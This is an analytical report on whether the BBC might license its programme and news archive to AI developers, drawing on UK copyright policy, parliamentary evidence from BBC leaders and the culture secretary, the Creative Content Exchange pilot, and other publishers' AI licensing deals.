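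On 18 March 2026, the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said that a copyright exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". The government named no new preference and said it would gather more evidence before changing the law. It also said it would not intervene in the licensing market for now. Baroness Keeley welcomed the government's confirmation of this position in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). She also asked ministers to rule out a new exception for commercial research and to legally require large developers to disclose their training sources.

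The BBC thus kept its legal right to refuse, which is better for a seller than the opt-out would have been. But a developer that expects Parliament to create some other exception has a reason to delay buying. It can also train its models abroad. In its report, the government expects most training to take place in the countries with the most permissive rules, where UK law may do little to protect a UK copyright owner. The BBC had evidently considered this before it wrote to Perplexity. According to The Guardian, it began registering the copyright in its news website in the United States in October 2024 so that it could claim statutory damages, which a court there can award without proof of actual loss.

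## What came of the talks

As of early December 2026, neither the BBC nor any AI developer appears to have announced an agreement to train models on the BBC's archive, and a search of news coverage since September found no such deal. When BBC Studios told Fry in November that demand for its footage was growing, it named YouTube producers, podcasters and social media publishers as the customers. The BBC's denial, which Arab News also carried, dates from March 2024.

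An unannounced deal is possible. Companies with shareholders have a strong reason to publicise AI licences. Getty Images' shares rose by as much as 108% in June 2026 after it agreed to bring its photographs into ChatGPT (Ingham, 2026, *Getty opens its archive to ChatGPT as OpenAI deal sends shares soaring*). The BBC has no share price to lift, and it might prefer to avoid a public argument with performers and producers. If it let a developer try out some news text that it owns outright, outsiders might not hear about it for a long time. The annual accounts of the BBC or BBC Studios might not reveal the deal either, because a small payment could be included in a larger total for licensing.

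A licence for drama and entertainment would be much harder to keep quiet, because many people outside the BBC would have to consent and Equity was campaigning on this issue. The lack of an announcement is therefore stronger evidence against a large deal for programmes than against a small one for news.

Getty is also BBC Motion Gallery's partner, but the deal Ingham describes is for photographs, so it is not evidence that BBC footage has reached OpenAI through Getty.

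### Brittin's evidence in July 2026

The BBC's head, Matt Brittin, told MPs that he had led Google's approach to partnerships with large news publishers around the world. In June 2026 he appointed as his deputy Rhodri Talfan Davies, who had announced in 2023 that the BBC wanted agreements with technology companies. Yet Brittin did not mention AI licences when he appeared before MPs on 8 July or before the Lords a week later.

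Brittin described AI to the Culture, Media and Sport Committee mainly as something that comes between the BBC and its audience. He said that chatbots bypass publishers and that the summaries in Google Search make people less likely to click through to the original. He also said AI had put Bitesize, the BBC's revision service for schools, "in jeopardy", because pupils now take their last-minute physics questions to chatbots. He did not argue that AI companies should therefore pay the BBC for retrieval, though a broadcaster could use the same facts to make that case.

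The MP Bayo Alaba twice asked Brittin about the back catalogue, and pointed out that Disney makes money from its old programmes. Both of Brittin's answers were about viewers. He wanted the BBC to have the rights to keep programmes on iPlayer for longer, and thought a strong platform for British programmes at home and abroad would be "amazing". No MP asked whether the BBC could sell the same programmes as training data.

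Brittin called technology "neutral" when he gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). The witnesses had not yet had a chance to correct the transcript. Baroness Keeley, the committee's chair, replied that many people in the creative industries would disagree, and reminded him how long the committee had spent on copyright. Brittin said he was happy to return to the subject, but nobody did.

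Later in the session Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor with three decades in AI research, asked about "sovereign" models, which a country builds under its own control. He said such a model might be six to eight months behind the best American ones and cost millions to train, while the leading companies spend trillions. Its builders would control all the training data and could follow UK law. He asked whether the BBC would own such a model, join a partnership, or buy or adapt one.

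Samir Shah, the BBC's chair, had just said "I do not think so" about the BBC developing its own large language model. He was comparing the BBC with companies that spend trillions, so he may not have been ruling out the smaller models that BBC researchers had been fine-tuning. Brittin saw an opportunity to help build a sovereign model, but only with partners. He thought it would need to come with a training programme for the public, and compared this to the BBC Micro, the home computer on which many British children learned to program.

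In 2024 Talfan Davies said the BBC might build a model "in partnership or unilaterally". Two years later its leaders were interested only in a partnership, at least for a large model. The BBC's archive would be an obvious source of training data for any British model, and the BBC might contribute recordings as a partner without selling access to them. But Brittin and Tarassenko did not discuss the archive, and Brittin described no actual project.

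### The YouTube partnership

In January 2026 the BBC agreed to make original programmes for YouTube, which Google owns, but the deal was not about licensing its archive. Brittin told MPs that the purpose was to "go where the audience is" and learn how to do that well. He told the Lords that the deal was made after he had left YouTube and before he joined the BBC.

The BBC's partnership with Google-owned YouTube is a deal to publish videos, not a licence to train AI on them. YouTube normally pays uploaders most of the advertising revenue their videos earn, but the BBC can't take advertising in the UK, so Brittin expected no income there from the partnership. He said the BBC could protect its copyright on YouTube and choose where its videos appeared.

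He did not mention AI training when he described the partnership to either committee. Whether Google may train on the videos the BBC uploads would depend on the contract and YouTube's general terms, and neither came up.

Brittin also said that, having seen YouTube from the inside, he didn't think the BBC's presence made much difference to it. That limits how much the BBC can demand for putting programmes there. But Google may care more about decades of unpublished recordings, which it can't get from other users.

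### Nandy's proposal for the archive

Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, appeared before MPs on 13 July, five days after Brittin. Alaba asked her only about old programmes on iPlayer, but she raised the possibility of AI licences herself. According to the transcript published by UK Parliament, she said the archive was one of the ways the BBC thought it could increase its commercial revenue, and that the MPs' session with the BBC had not covered it in any detail.

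She added that the BBC could "use its archive to help drive AI systems" by offering the material for a fee through the Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace the government is developing. The BBC would have more money for programmes and the AI systems would improve, which she called "a potential win-win there if we get it right".

Nandy's remarks are much stronger evidence of interest in selling the archive to AI developers than the anonymous reports of 2024, but the interest is the government's. She spoke of a deal only as a possibility. If the BBC had already signed a large licence, she would probably have known, since she is negotiating its charter, and would have had little reason to describe it that way. She said Brittin was keen to overcome the obstacles to using the archive, but he has not publicly endorsed her plan for AI.

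Alaba suggested that the BBC could start with the part of the catalogue that it owns or that is free of other people's rights, "even just 10%, 15% or 20%". These figures were illustrative, and nobody at the hearing said how large that part is. Nandy replied that rights were only one of the problems. BBC staff had told her that the archiving system needed an upgrade and that the right footage was hard to find. She said that when the BBC is short of money, investment in archives "inevitably goes first", because nobody starts by cutting popular programmes.

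So the BBC may have to spend money before it can earn any. A developer that wants 10,000 hours of regional news, for example, can't use a catalogue in which staff struggle to find a single report. Nandy said the government had to solve this as part of the new charter, and that the BBC would first need enough income to invest. But she also told MPs that it wasn't for the government to dictate how the BBC should innovate.

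### How the Creative Content Exchange would work

The government had been considering such sales since at least January 2025, when its AI Opportunities Action Plan proposed a dataset of British media that developers could license. In June 2025 it announced the exchange as part of a £380 million investment package. *Creative Content Exchange*, from the government's research funding body, UKRI, describes a marketplace for "selling, buying, licensing and enabling permitted access" to digitised cultural and creative material. A team at the Natural History Museum is running the pilot.

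A museum, for example, would offer its digitised photographs through the exchange. An AI company could then license them on standard terms, without the two sides drafting a contract from scratch. They would still have to agree on a price, because the government intends to leave pricing to the market. It does not plan to run the exchange and wants it to be commercially independent by 2030.

Nandy had explained the reasoning in evidence to the Lords on 13 January 2026, according to *How the Creative Content Exchange plays into UK AI policy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons. She said that owners and developers argue over fair payment because there is no market and therefore no agreed price, and that they settle most disputes in court, which favours whoever can afford it. She described the National Archives, the British Library and the BBC as "sitting on what we think is a gold-mine"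 of content and data, but said they lacked the trust and the incentives to share it.

Nandy's officials were less certain of the data's value. Ruth Hannant, a senior civil servant in her department, called the 12-month pilot "a research undertaking". It was meant to test whether the data held by public bodies has commercial value, whether they can get a fair price for it, and whether combining many collections makes them worth more. Hannant said there would be a review halfway through, before any decision to go further.

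The BBC was not in the first group of participants. The Museums Association's *Museums to take part in AI marketplace pilot* (2026) lists 12 institutions, including the Imperial War Museums, the Science Museum Group and the V&A. Of the three organisations Nandy had mentioned to the Lords, only the National Archives was on the list. UKRI said in July that the pilot team was working with "a growing cohort" of organisations, but did not name them. The BBC could have joined by then, though Nandy still described its participation as a possibility that month.

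Pinsent Masons cited as a precedent the Copyright Hub, an online service for licensing copyright works that ministers backed almost 15 years ago. It launched after a pilot but never caught on as a universal system. The new exchange faces a similar difficulty, since copyright owners will join only if buyers are paying, and buyers will come only if there is enough good material. The BBC could help attract buyers because its archive is so large.

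Standard terms would help the BBC more with staff-written news than with drama, because for drama it would still need the agreement of the other rights holders. Performers may not readily agree. In the week that the government named the pilot's participants, the performers' union Equity and four other organisations warned of the "industrial-scale theft" of British culture by AI companies.

### A common standard for news

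In February 2026 the BBC founded SPUR, the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition, with the Financial Times, The Guardian, Sky News and The Telegraph. SPUR aims to develop industry standards for AI licences. It is not a collective licensing body, as Press Gazette's *New AI licensing scheme helps smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* explains.

SPUR would leave each member to negotiate and sign its own contracts, whereas a collective licensing body signs on behalf of its members, collects the money and shares it out. If SPUR's members agreed on how a chatbot should credit a news story, for instance, the BBC could put that wording into a contract with a developer, but it would still have to find the developer and agree on a fee.

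Common standards might make those negotiations easier. A representative of the scheme for smaller publishers told Press Gazette that AI companies complain, "whether sincerely or not", that it is too difficult to get permission for so much content. The representative was promoting that scheme as a solution, but the complaint is believable, because a developer that wanted British news would otherwise have to negotiate a different contract with every publisher.

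The Guardian and the Financial Times had already licensed content to AI developers when they helped found SPUR, while the BBC, another founder, had no known deal. The BBC's membership shows that it wants a say in the terms on which developers use news, but not that it is close to agreeing terms for itself.

### What other publishers have been paid

AI developers have been willing to pay other publishers large sums. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI averages at least $50 million a year, based on figures reported by Press Gazette, and its licence to Meta is reportedly worth up to $50 million a year. New agreements were still appearing in October 2026, when Press Gazette named CNN and Reach, the publisher of the Mirror and the Express, as Google's latest AI news partners.

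If the BBC earned $50 million a year (roughly £40 million), that would cover less than a tenth of the £500 million Brittin has to cut. There is no good reason to think that News Corp's price is the right one for the BBC's archive.

News Corp sells journalism, much of it written by its own staff, and publishes more every day. A developer can use it for retrieval as well as training. The BBC could offer something similar from BBC News, but its archive is unusual mainly for its old sound and video. A company building a video model might value these recordings more than newspaper articles, especially if it couldn't get comparable ones elsewhere.

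The headline figures also combine payments for different things. Part of the fee may be for protection from a lawsuit, and that part wouldn't apply to tapes that have never been online. Meta may pay less than the reported "up to" $50 million. Perplexity's shared pool for publishers isn't a price for anyone's archive. Getty's licence is a closer comparison in one respect, because it covers a large collection of pictures, but Ingham doesn't give its price.

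Finally, the BBC would keep less of each pound from a programme licence than a publisher that owns everything it sells, because it would have to pay the other rights holders and cover the cost of preparing the recordings.
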